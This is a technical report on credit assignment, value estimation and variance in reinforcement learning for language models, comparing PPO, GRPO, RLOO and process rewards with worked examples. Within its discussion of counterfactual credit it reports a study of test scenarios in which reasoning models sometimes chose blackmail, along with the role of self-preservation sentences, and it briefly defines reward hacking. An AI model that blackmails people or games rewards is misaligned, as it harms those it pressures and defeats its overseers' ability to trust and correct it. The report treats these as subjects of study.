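# Temporal credit assignment and unstable value estimation in reinforcement learning for language models

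## Generating text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a system's behaviour by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes actions that tended to precede high reward more probable. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, during which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later reward.

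A language model often generates a long sequence of tokens and receives only one piece of feedback, whether the result was right or wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for a school-level maths problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Sequences are even longer for agents, which are models that use tools over many rounds to work through a task. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens per task.

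Many training algorithms deal with this by estimating, at each point in the text, how well the attempt is likely to turn out. The estimates usually come from a second network that is still learning, and its errors can bias or destabilise the language model's training. It is a separate and harder question whether these errors also explain reward hacking (raising the measured reward in a way that fails or harms the intended task) and hallucination (a false or unsupported statement presented as fact).

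### Tokens and turns

In this setting the policy, written π, is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice:

- The state sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far.
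- The action aₜ is the next token, drawn at random from π(aₜ | sₜ).
- The transition appends that token to the text. No chance enters here: the state and the action together fix the next state.
- The reward is zero at every token except the end-of-sequence token, where the finished response receives its score.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, a maximum length ensures that every response ends.

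Text generation doesn't have to be modeled with each token as an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) also describes single-response training as a contextual bandit, a problem with exactly one decision. The model receives a prompt, produces an entire response, and gets a reward. Because the whole response is a single action, there is no credit to divide among its tokens.

When a language model acts as an agent, the environment inserts text between the model's responses, such as search results, program output or the contents of a web page. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses WebShop, a simulated shop in which the model searches for products, picks an item, sets its colour or size and buys it. The paper defines the decision process at the level of turns. The state is the full history of exchanges plus the latest input from the environment, and the action is the model's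 entire response. One can instead keep the token-level process and ignore the environment's tokens when computing the update. The state then grows by one token at a time within a response, but by a whole block of the environment's text between responses. Li and colleagues argue that this mixture makes values harder to learn. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the agent model ROME, likewise takes a chunk of interaction as its unit, with transitions that depend on the random responses of external tools.

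Some tasks have more random environments than others. Murphy notes that an agent typically doesn't know the effect of its action in advance, and that the effect may be random and may be irreversible. By contrast, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes deterministic transitions and uses a text adventure game as its example. In the game, the command "go south" has a fixed result, but the player reads only a partial description of the new location. Zhang's formulation for agents includes both random transitions and hidden state. The text the model reads may omit facts it needs to succeed, such as a change another program has made to a file.

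### Where the reward comes from

Two sources of reward dominate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, itself usually built on a language model, to their choices. As Murphy describes it, the usual fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

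P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score from the reward model. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance of preference, and a difference of 0 to an even chance. The trained reward model can then score answers that no human has read, which makes it usable for summaries, poems and general advice. It remains a fitted approximation to what the raters wanted.

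Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the output. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0. This check is easier to trust than a preference model, but it ignores anything it doesn't inspect, so a correct final answer earns 1 regardless of the reasoning before it. Whether the score comes from a learned model or a program, it normally arrives once, at the end, and is called the outcome reward in this report.

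### Return, value and advantage

The return from a given point is the total reward from there to the end. General reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1 so that they count for less. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, practitioners training language models on preferences set γ = 1 because they want to improve the whole response. With one final reward and no discounting, the return from every point in a response equals the outcome reward.

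The value function V(s) is the expected return when the current policy continues from text s. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability that the final answer is correct. This value depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-finished proof has a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one, and its value changes as training changes the model.

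The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the next action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average choice at that point. Its average over the policy's possible actions there is zero by definition.

When the transition only appends a token, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and so

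A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero before the end of the response, so a token's advantage is the change it causes in the probability of success.

### A three-step example

Suppose a model writes a correct solution to a maths problem in three steps. Step 1 restates the problem, step 2 finds the substitution that opens it up, and step 3 does the remaining arithmetic. Treat each step as one action and suppose that the true probabilities of success are these:

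| Point in the solution | Probability of success | Advantage of the step just written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The restatement left the value unchanged, the substitution raised it by 0.4, and the arithmetic added the remaining 0.1 by removing the last chance of error. The three advantages sum to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. They sum to this difference because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the reward and the starting value. The same cancellation happens within a step, so if step 2 has forty tokens, their advantages sum to 0.4. For an incorrect solution to the same problem, the total would be −0.5.

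This substitution raises the probability of success by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. If the policy finds it half of the time, its other second steps must have an average success probability of 0.1, because the average over all second steps must equal the probability before the step, 0.5.

In an agent task, the change in value after an action can differ from the action's advantage. Suppose an agent with a success probability of 0.5 runs a web search. The search is equally likely to return a useful page, which raises the probability to 0.9, or a poor one, which lowers it to 0.3. The action-value of searching is therefore 0.6, and its advantage is 0.1. But in any single attempt the value changes by +0.4 or −0.2, mostly because of luck in which page the search returns.

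### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise J(θ), the average reward over prompts and sampled responses. The policy gradient is the direction in weight space in which J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the sampled token more probable. The advantage multiplies this term, so a token with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage becomes less likely, and one with zero advantage contributes nothing. The expectation E is an average over responses that the policy samples.

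Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which the gradient of the average reward equals the average of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. Since that probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The transition probabilities do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient, and the method needs no model of how a tool or a website behaves. At this stage, the full outcome reward multiplies every token's term. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because a single score reflects thousands of random choices.

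Subtracting a number called a baseline from the return, before multiplying by the gradient ∇ log π, reduces the noise in the update. The baseline does not change the average update as long as it does not depend on the action being judged. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one however the weights change, so ∇ log π averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives an average of zero.

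For example, suppose the policy gets a one-token answer right half the time, and let z be the network output that sets the log-odds of the right token. The gradient ∇ log π with respect to z is then 0.5 for the right token and −0.5 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a right answer pushes z up by 0.5 and a wrong answer does nothing, for an average push of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The baseline leaves the average unchanged and, in this example, reduces the variance to zero.

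The natural baseline at each point in a text is the value V(s). Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. Lambert notes that the exact advantage would give the lowest variance theoretically possible, but the exact values are unknown during training.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates values with a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the value of every prefix of the response. The critic is typically another copy of the language model with a numerical output. PPO usually converts its predictions into token-by-token advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which takes a weighted mixture of later predictions and the final reward. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the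 weights that generated the text. It then maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the token's advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps a similar limit on the updates but drops the critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. If four of eight attempts at the example problem are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each token of the correct solution gets +1, whether it is in the idle restatement or the decisive substitution. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there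 is no update. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. Han and Hu show that this does little harm. Without the division by the standard deviation, it only shrinks the update by a constant factor, (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses.

OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT in 2022, with a reward model learned from human comparisons. GRPO spread later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. At that time, reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pre-training. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% of the GPU-hours of its pre-training, compared with more than 170% for Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in October 2026.

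Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after R1 to save memory, keep training simple and avoid unreliable value estimates. Long agent tasks have since revived interest in critics. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but moved to PPO for GLM-5.2 because the attempts ran so long that the team cut them into pieces, which it could not easily average as a group.

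Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 with language models and the rest on small simulated control tasks. PPO generally performed better when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On single-response maths problems, PPO's lead disappeared by a batch size of about 1,000 responses. For command-line agents, it disappeared at about 2,000, the largest batch size tested on that task, but that comparison used only one training run per setting.

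## What it means to credit one step

Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961 with games such as chess in mind, where a vast number of decisions lead to a single win or loss. He saw that dividing the credit equally works only in special cases, where the decisions are largely independent. GRPO still gives every token in a response equal credit.

Researchers have never agreed on what each step's share of the credit should measure. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) found that they broadly agree on an informal idea of credit, the influence of an action on an outcome, but calculate it in many different ways. The survey writes a measure of credit as a function K(c, a, g), which takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a number for the action's influence. It compares ten such measures, including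 the action-value and the advantage, and doesn't choose a best one.

Credit also differs from optimality. In one of their examples, an agent makes several choices, but only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. After a good first choice, the agent will reach the reward whatever it does next. Every later action is therefore optimal, but none deserves credit because any alternative would have done as well.

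In work on language models, "credit" usually means the change in predicted success after a step, the difference the step made compared with a stated alternative, or a judge's opinion that the step looks good. The same step can receive high credit under one of these definitions and low credit under another.

### Change in predicted success

The advantage measures credit in this sense. In the three-step maths example, the substitution raised the value from 0.5 to 0.9, so its advantage was 0.4. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity progress.

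Some process reward models, which score each intermediate step, use the probability itself instead of the change. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for instance, defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given everything written so far. A step's score therefore also reflects the steps before it. In the example, the final arithmetic scores 1 and the substitution 0.9, although the substitution raised the probability the most.

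Both numbers depend on which model finishes the solution. In an example from Pignatelli and colleagues, picking up a key is worthless if the policy never goes on to open the door. Suppose the model finishing the maths solution can make four attempts from any point and keep a correct one if there is one. A success probability of p then becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The substitution now raises the probability from 0.94 to almost 1, so its credit drops from 0.4 to 0.06. On a harder problem, where a step raises the single-attempt probability from 0.02 to 0.1, four attempts increase the step's credit from 0.08 to 0.27. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend measuring progress with a different model from the one in training. It should be neither so strong that it succeeds after good and bad steps alike, nor so weak that it always fails.

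Knowing the result changes the number again. The hindsight advantage, another measure in the survey by Pignatelli and colleagues, compares how often the policy takes an action with how often that action appears among attempts that ended with the same return z:

(1 − π(a | s) / P(a | s, z)) · z

The policy finds the substitution in half of its attempts, but 90% of its successful attempts contain it. The substitution's credit after a success is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Its credit after a failure is 0 because z is 0. Since 90% of attempts with the substitution succeed, its average credit over those attempts is 0.4, which equals the ordinary advantage.

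### The difference from an alternative

Zhang defines causal credit as a contrast between two actions taken from the same restored state:

Δ(q; ρ) = E[ R(a) − R(a′) ], with a′ drawn from q

Here a is the action taken, a′ is a reference action, and R is the final reward that follows each. The symbol ρ covers everything after the action: the policy that continues, the length limit, the scoring and the handling of randomness. If an experimenter restores the same state before each action and applies the same ρ to both, the average difference in reward over repeated trials is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

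When the reference is a fresh draw from the policy, and the same policy continues, Δ equals the advantage, because the average reward after a fresh draw is V(s). Other references give other answers. For the substitution, which leads to success with probability 0.9:

| Reference action | Success after the reference | Credit of the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw from the policy | 0.5 | 0.4 |
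| One of the policy's other second steps, on average | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A rare alternative method that also works | 0.85 | 0.05 |

All three figures are correct. A claim that a step "caused" the success is incomplete until it names the alternative.

The source of the alternative text also matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the models' reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from another context barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

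Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues first replaced each sentence with a different one and let the model continue freely. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. They then counted only the continuations in which the removed idea never came back, and sentences that formed a plan looked more important than the others. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision.

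### A judge's opinion

A human or machine judge can grade a step without sampling any continuation. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6 reads a problem, the reasoning so far and a candidate next step. It then grades the step on validity (valid, minor issue or invalid) and local progress (substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful).

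*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) argues that developers had confused checking whether the current step is correct with predicting whether the solution will succeed. The team labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways, by sampling continuations and by asking a language model to judge each step. The two methods agreed on the location of errors in only about 40% of the solutions.

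The team then trained a scoring model on each set of labels and tested how well it found the first wrong step in new solutions. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions. Labels from continuations gave 40.1, labels from the judge 46.5, and a smaller set of human labels 56.5. When the models instead had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with 65.9% correct for continuation labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. Those last gaps are small, but the error-finding scores show that predicting success well is a poor substitute for checking steps.

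*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learned step scores may reward fluent but incorrect reasoning. One remedy is to compare a judge's estimates with exact values where these are available. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) does so in a small corridor world, where an agent must fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. A language model reads what happened after each action and writes advice. The change this advice causes in the policy's action probabilities serves as an estimate of the advantage. The estimates came close to the true advantages with about a hundredth of the samples that plain averaging of returns needed. The same check isn't possible in a software project, which is far more complex than the corridor and where nobody can calculate the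 true advantages.

### A wrong step that the model later corrects

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits, at four bits each, make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). The researchers sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of the model's reasoning. The share of correct answers fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The model eventually reached 19 and explained its earlier mistake.

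In a simplified example, a wrong step lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.2, a correction raises it to 0.9, and the remaining work brings it to 1. The changes are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, which add up to 0.5, the same total as for a solution with no mistake. Training on these changes discourages the error and encourages the correction, whereas GRPO would reinforce both equally. A judge would also agree that the wrong step is bad.

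Now suppose the model always catches this error. The probability stays at 0.5 after the wrong step, so the step's credit is zero, but a judge still marks the step invalid. The false statement is harmless if only the final answer matters, but not if someone is going to rely on the reasoning.

Turning success probabilities into labels can add further error. In one of their labelling schemes, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen counted a step as correct if any one of eight continuations reached the right answer. With a success probability of 0.2, the wrong step would pass this test 83% of the time. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies the same flaw and instead divides the success rate after the step by the success rate from the bare problem. The step counts as correct if this ratio, 0.4 in this example, clears a threshold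 set with the help of human labels.

### The same record, opposite effects

Sometimes no calculation on the recorded text can recover the causal effect. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The visible text is always the same, the action always matches the hidden variable, and the reward is always 1.

To make this concrete, imagine logs from a human operator who handles a slow server. The server is either stuck or healthy. The operator can see which from a status light, but the logs don't mention it. The operator restarts the server when it is stuck and leaves it alone when it is healthy, and the task always succeeds. Two different worlds fit these logs:

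| Hidden state | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Restart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, a stuck server recovers only if restarted, and restarting a healthy one does no harm. The average effect of restarting, compared with leaving the server alone, is +½. In world B, a stuck server recovers by itself, and restarting a healthy one makes the task fail. The average effect is −½. The logs are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them wouldn't help distinguish the two.

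The example depends on the action carrying information about the hidden state that the text omits. This can happen with human demonstrations, or with logs that leave out part of what the agent saw. A language model that samples its action from the recorded text alone can't base that action on the hidden state, so comparing average rewards over many attempts from the same text would show whether the action helps or hurts. But few agent histories repeat exactly, and restoring the state is a more direct solution.

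### Restoring the state

For pure text, restoring a state takes very little computation, because one only has to feed the prompt and the partial response back into the model. The copy isn't perfect, because rounding errors depend on how the software groups its calculations. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on school-level maths problems. He took tokens where the model was nearly undecided between two options and estimated each token's credit by comparing four continuations from the chosen token with four from the runner-up. Among tokens with a non-zero estimate in at least one run, the estimates from re-fed text and from the saved internal state differed in sign (positive, negative or zero) 34% of the time. Even two identical runs from the saved state differed in sign 15% of the time.

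Most of these changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and only about 4% of the estimates flipped between positive and negative. The errors roughly averaged out, so they matter little for training that pools many tokens, but more for studies that single out individual "critical" tokens. Software that fixes the order of the calculations removed the differences completely.

The problem is harder when agents act on outside systems, because a developer can save and reload a sandboxed file system but not a live website, another company's database or a customer's mood. Web pages change between visits, and services time out or limit the number of requests. Zhang therefore grades claims about credit by their evidence. The strongest evidence is reruns from a restored state, followed by logged data with explicit assumptions about what the logs omit, then a model's account of what would have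 happened, and finally predictions or opinions that nobody has checked against reruns. A critic's value estimates start in this last group.

Zhang also lists six conditions that make credit hard to establish, and counts how many of 42 papers on credit assignment propose a method that responds to each:

| Condition | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure | The same text can lead to different behaviour in the environment | 24 |
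| Partial observability | The record omits facts that affect the outcome | 10 |
| Limited replay | Nobody can repeat the situation exactly | 19 |
| Heterogeneous actions | Tokens, tool calls and messages are not comparable units | 20 |
| Weak local verifiability | No reliable check exists for intermediate steps | 32 |
| Agent coupling | One agent's action changes how other agents behave | 7 |

### Tokens, steps and turns

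Credit also depends on how finely one divides the text. Tokens are the smallest unit, but a token that the policy was certain to produce has an advantage of exactly zero, however necessary it is. If the first token of a sentence determines the method and the rest of the sentence is then certain, that first token gets all the credit.

The same effect appears with whole sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set a plan or reconsidered earlier work shifted the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The calculations were necessary, but the plan had often made them predictable. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranked calculations highest. It also underrated sentence 13 in the hexadecimal problem, where the model had chosen a better approach but hadn't yet used it.

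A reasoning step is easier for people to interpret than a token, but its boundaries are set by convention. Setlur and colleagues start a new step at each line break, while the Qwen team starts one at each blank line. If the wrong step and its correction in the earlier example are grouped into one step, the combined credit is −0.3 + 0.7 = +0.4, and training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

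For agents, a turn is a natural unit of credit because the environment responds after each one. A turn's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages, so it can be high because of a sound plan even if the same turn contains a badly worded search query. Credits need not add up this way when they compare a step with some other reference action, such as leaving the step out. For example, if an agent checks its work twice and either check would catch a certain error, removing one check changes nothing, so each gets zero credit. Removing both would let the error through, so the two checks treated as a single unit get full credit for catching it.

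## Learning from a single reward at the end

The simplest training methods give every token in a response the same credit, computed from the outcome reward. The resulting update can be correct on average, but the update from a single batch of responses may be far from that average.

### Rare successes

Suppose the reward R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of success on a given prompt. Then p is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses y. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), its gradient is

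∇p = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y), summed over correct y, = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

The last expression is an average over sampled responses, so a single sampled response gives an unbiased estimate of it, g = R(y) ∇ log π(y). This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Now take a prompt with only one correct response. As *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out, on the way to an argument about hallucination, g is then zero with probability 1 − p and a fixed vector with probability p. If that vector has length v, the mean of g has length pv and its standard deviation is v√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

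noise / mean = √((1 − p) / p)

The noise-to-signal ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Averaging over N independent responses divides it by √N, so at p = 0.01 it takes about 100 attempts at the prompt to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. If several different responses are correct, their gradients usually point in different directions, which raises the ratio further. *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses the inverse square of this ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio, and shows that the expected improvement from one update depends on it.

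A baseline helps much less when successes are rare than when they are common. In the earlier one-token example, where z sets the log-odds of the right answer, a baseline of p removes all the noise at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it lowers the ratio of noise to signal only from 9.9 to 9.8, because almost all the noise comes from whether the batch contains a success.

### Long responses

In many reinforcement learning problems, rewards arrive throughout the task. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so a policy gradient algorithm can multiply each action's term in the gradient estimate by only the rewards that follow. This reduces noise in the estimate without changing its average. This doesn't help when a language model receives its whole reward at the end, because every token comes before the reward.

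The gradient ∇ log π(y) is a sum with one term per token, and each term averages zero given the text before it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare this sum to a random walk because its variance grows with the number of tokens. The final reward then multiplies the whole sum. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, tested this growth on a 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 128 responses to one maths question, computed the gradient from each, and measured its squared distance from the average of all 128. For the last layer's attention weights, this distance rose in proportion to response length.

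Longer tasks also tend to have lower success rates. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse tasks made of n sub-problems, all of which the model must solve. If it solves each with probability q, it succeeds with probability qⁿ, and the mean of the update relative to its noise shrinks like the square root of that. With q = 0.8, the formula for a single attempt gives these values:

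| Sub-problems | Probability of success | Noise relative to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 9 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 87 |

In one of their simulated tasks, it took more than 12 million samples to see a single success.

Responses have been getting longer. Toby Ord reports in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that the May 2025 version used about 23,000. According to Zhang, agent tasks take 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Ord guessed that a 2025 agent would write about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

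### One number for every step

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of G responses and score each one.
2. For each response, average the rewards of the other G − 1.
3. Subtract this average from the response's own reward.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token in the response.

A baseline computed from the other responses is valid because they don't depend on the tokens of the one being scored. GRPO instead subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

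The maths problem from the first section has a success probability of 0.5. The rewards of the other responses therefore average 0.5 over many groups, and a correct solution gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 on average, for every step. In a particular group of eight with four correct solutions, three of the other seven are correct. The RLOO baseline is then 3/7, or 0.43, and the advantage is 0.57. The last three columns below use this group:

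| Step | True advantage | RLOO | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Substitution | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1 |

A wrong solution in the same group gets the same numbers with a minus sign. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the RLOO baseline as an estimate of the value at the initial state only. The baseline doesn't change after the model finds the substitution, although the true value has risen to 0.9.

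### Right on average, but noisy

The table makes uniform credit look plainly wrong, since the idle restatement gets as much as the decisive substitution. But the errors cancel over many responses. Take a baseline of exactly 0.5, and consider each step in turn:

- Half of the solutions with the restatement succeed and get +0.5, and half fail and get −0.5. The average is 0, the true advantage.
- Of the solutions with the substitution, 90% get +0.5 and 10% get −0.5. The average is 0.4, again the true advantage.
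- After the substitution, correct arithmetic always gets +0.5 instead of 0.1, and wrong arithmetic gets −0.5 instead of −0.9. Both numbers are 0.4 too high.

The shared error of 0.4 in the arithmetic step doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. The average final reward after choosing token aₜ is Q(sₜ, aₜ), and subtracting a baseline b leaves A(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ) − b. Since V(sₜ) − b is the same for every token the policy could have chosen, it adds nothing to the average update.

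With a valid baseline, uniform credit gives the same average update as exact advantages would, provided the current policy generated the responses. The update is unbiased but noisy, because most of the credit in any one response may be wrong.

More data reduces noise but not bias. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that GRPO trailed PPO with small batches and caught up as the batches grew.

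The noise can still be large. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step in solutions to competition maths problems changed the probability of success, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. Uniform credit pushes all of these steps up or down anyway. Suppose the example solution also contains many choices of wording, each a coin flip with its own log-odds and no effect on success. With a baseline of 0.5, the substitution gets an average push of 0.2, while each choice of wording gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random. A hundred such choices add noise of 2.5 to the update (0.25 × √100), and 10,000 add 25. With exact advantages, the wording would get no push. In a real network, the choices share weights, so random pushes on the wording also disturb the choice of method.

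Noise in the gradient can be enough to make training collapse, even when the noise is unbiased. Li, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with group-mean baselines, always on fresh responses from the current policy. The runs improved for hundreds of steps, but after a period of high gradient variance, the size of the gradient surged and scores on competition maths fell sharply. A baseline that gives more weight to the noisier responses kept training stable, and with groups of 4 it matched the performance of groups of 32.

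### Groups that all fail or all succeed

A group whose responses all get the same reward produces no update. If each response succeeds with probability p, all eight responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% at p = 0.01 and 43% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.5, the probability that all eight fail is 0.4%, and the probability that all eight succeed is the same.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this calculation to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts each by an 8-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%. All 64 recorded attempts had the same result for 11% of the problems, as the model never solved 4% of the problems in the set and always solved 7%.

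Larger groups help most with hard prompts, but they require more compute. Bay and Yearick compare the average GRPO update from a finite group with the one from an unlimited group. Reaching 95% of the full update takes a group of 11 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and a group of 69 for a prompt with a 5% success rate.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The update step then doesn't process groups that provide no learning signal, though the model has already used computation to generate them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, among the mixed groups that remain, the group mean overstates the success rate on hard prompts and understates it on easy ones. For example, with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the true advantage of a correct response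 is 0.9, but the average estimate is 0.79. For a wrong response, the true advantage is −0.1 and the average estimate is −0.17.

This is consistent with the claim that uniform credit is unbiased. A discarded group would have contributed zero, so leaving it out can't change the direction of a prompt's average update. Counting only mixed groups makes that update larger, by a factor of 1.8 in this example. The bias is in the individual advantages and in the weight each prompt receives. The remedy from Yang and colleagues therefore reweights prompts by difficulty, and it improved results on five maths benchmarks.

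### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory gives another way to describe the weakness of a single reward. A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A binary reward given at the end of an attempt provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the probability of success p is 0.5. The average falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits, but about 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides little information because it was almost certain.

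In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines used this bound to estimate that a training run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, can absorb at most 320,000 bits. The company reasoned that such a run shouldn't need to adjust all of a model's weights. It tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version, with 3 million trainable parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, learned as well as full training did. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

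Ord compares the bound with pre-training, where he estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest agent tasks, he estimates that pre-training provides around a million times more information per unit of computation. He suspects that reinforcement learning therefore produces deep skill in the areas it trains but less breadth than pre-training.

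The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that if each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts from one success in 100,000 spends most of its training where attempts carry almost no information. Training is efficient only in the last stretch, when success rates are well above 1%. This would explain why developers rely on pre-training to reach that stretch.

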